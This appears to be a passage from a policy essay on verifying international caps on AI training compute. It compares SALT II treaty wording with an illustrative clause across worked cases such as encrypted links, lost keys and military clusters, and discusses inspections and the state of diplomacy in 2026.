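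The bank trains a fraud detector with 1 billion weights on 100 billion fragments of transaction data. By the rule of thumb for training, this takes 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about 420 chip-hours at the slower speed from earlier examples. The bank complies under either text. But under the SALT II wording the verifier would have to trust the bank about the size of the run, while a count of chip-hours shows that the run was too small to matter, whatever the bank was doing.

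The laboratory trains a model with 20 billion weights on 4.2 trillion fragments. The run takes about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, half the cap, and occupies 1,000 chips for 14.6 days. A count alone cannot show that the laboratory stayed under the cap, because a more efficient operator could have exceeded it in the same 350,000 chip-hours. The verifier therefore needs the log, and the laboratory opens selected parts of it in the agreed equipment. Opening the log might not help the laboratory under the SALT II wording, which protects verification by national technical means. A rival could still accuse the laboratory of denying data to listening posts abroad, even if it cooperated fully with inspectors on site.

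The SALT II wording has some advantage in the case of the encrypted link. Suppose a company trains a model at two sites, discovers that thieves have copied data from the cable between them, and encrypts the link. Unknown to the company, a foreign intelligence agency had also been tapping the cable. Under the SALT II wording, the agency's government would have grounds to complain, although complaining would expose the tap and the company would have an excellent excuse. Under the illustrative clause, the government would have no grounds to complain, so it would lose a useful source and have to rely on the listed evidence. If that evidence included copies of the traffic, the company would also have to keep the new keys and open selected records.

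In the large job, the 500 unattested chips run for 90 days at a site of 10,000. They use 1.08 million chip-hours, nearly four times what an efficient operator needs to reach the cap. SALT II did not require anyone to produce an attestation, and an operator that supplies none may not have encrypted anything. Under the illustrative clause, the operator must account for the chips with a log if the job was training, or with current measurements if it was not. Scher and Thiergart suggest that verification should make a prohibited run take more than 100 times as long as it otherwise would. By that standard, fewer than 100 of the site's 10,000 chips could go unaccounted for.

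The lost key shows that the clause's deadline can be too short. If the laboratory can't open the models it saved on one day of its run, it can repeat that day's training in the agreed equipment, starting from the last readable model. Because of rounding, the result may not match the lost file's hash, but it should come close to the next readable model. If the laboratory has lost the keys to all its saved models, it has to repeat the whole run, which takes 14.6 days on the same chips, and the clause allows only 14. The technical body should be able to extend the deadline, provided that nobody uses the model in the meantime. Even with an extension, the clause is harsh on a developer that was merely careless. The SALT II wording is more lenient, since an accident would lead only to a discussion of "unintended impeding", but a dishonest developer could also claim that it lost its keys by accident.

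The military cluster is the hardest case. If an army trains a secret model on 2,000 H100s, it uses up the annual allowance in 70 hours. After that, the content is subject to the same checks as any other. For sensitive sites, Scher and colleagues would allow more automated checks and less physical access for foreign inspectors, though they note that unequal treatment could make an agreement look unfair. Under the SALT II wording, the two governments would argue about whether military secrecy was an innocent reason to encrypt.

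### What the list gives away

Graybeal's argument against listing telemetry channels also applies to this clause, because a rival could take special care to falsify the listed records.

The danger is smaller for AI, because the list of evidence depends more on the limits than on what anyone's intelligence agencies collect. Anyone can work out that checking a cap on training FLOP requires the number of weights and the amount of data. The parties can also list more evidence than they need, including things their agencies already know, so that no single item reveals a gap in their knowledge. Sampling workloads at random hides which ones have aroused suspicion.

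Changes to the list would reveal more. If a government asked for a new item a week after a company had encrypted a cable, the company could guess why. Fixed reviews every six months would make the connection harder to see, especially if the technical body made the proposals and several governments had contributed to them. A government that needed a change sooner would have to wait or hint at its reason.

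Suspicions about undeclared sites remain a problem. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, both the United States and China must agree to a challenge inspection, so either could veto one on its own territory. A government would have to disclose enough intelligence to persuade the state it suspected. The version from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies requires only a majority of a 15-member council. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would let unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically, because states rarely request challenge inspections when the suspect has a powerful ally. An automatic trigger would also spare governments from revealing their sources, but it could work only where someone was already measuring the activity.

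### Foreign checks on secret work

Governments may refuse to let foreigners check their most secret computing. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the number of on-site inspections a year summed up the difference between the American and Soviet positions on a comprehensive nuclear test ban. The United States wanted seven and the Soviet Union offered three. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were hard to detect from a distance.

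The current politics are not encouraging either. President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that the United States rejected international regulation of AI, according to AFP's *Trump rejects international regulation of AI* (2026). Many international discussions of AI and security still focus on terminology and concerns rather than concrete measures, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute.

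But governments have accepted intrusive checks before. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years, and Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. The treaty let inspectors weigh and sometimes X-ray departing vehicles, but not enter the factory itself. Inspectors could similarly check a military data centre's chip-hours, power and network traffic without opening its training log. These checks would reveal less than the log, but they would also prove less.

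There is also some diplomacy to build on. In the same month as Trump's speech, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc (2026), *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The agreement also included a channel for reporting incidents (Stan (2026), *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Neither arrangement obliges anyone to admit an inspector. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly (2026)) argues that governments can constrain advanced AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit,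 but whether governments will allow this for their armed forces is a separate question.

No wording can make a government accept checks it considers intolerable. If neither side would accept checks on its military clusters, the negotiators could openly exempt them, as their predecessors exempted underground nuclear tests in 1963. A state with 2,000 exempt H100s could then reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about six days, and its rival would have to decide whether a limit on civilian training alone was worth having.
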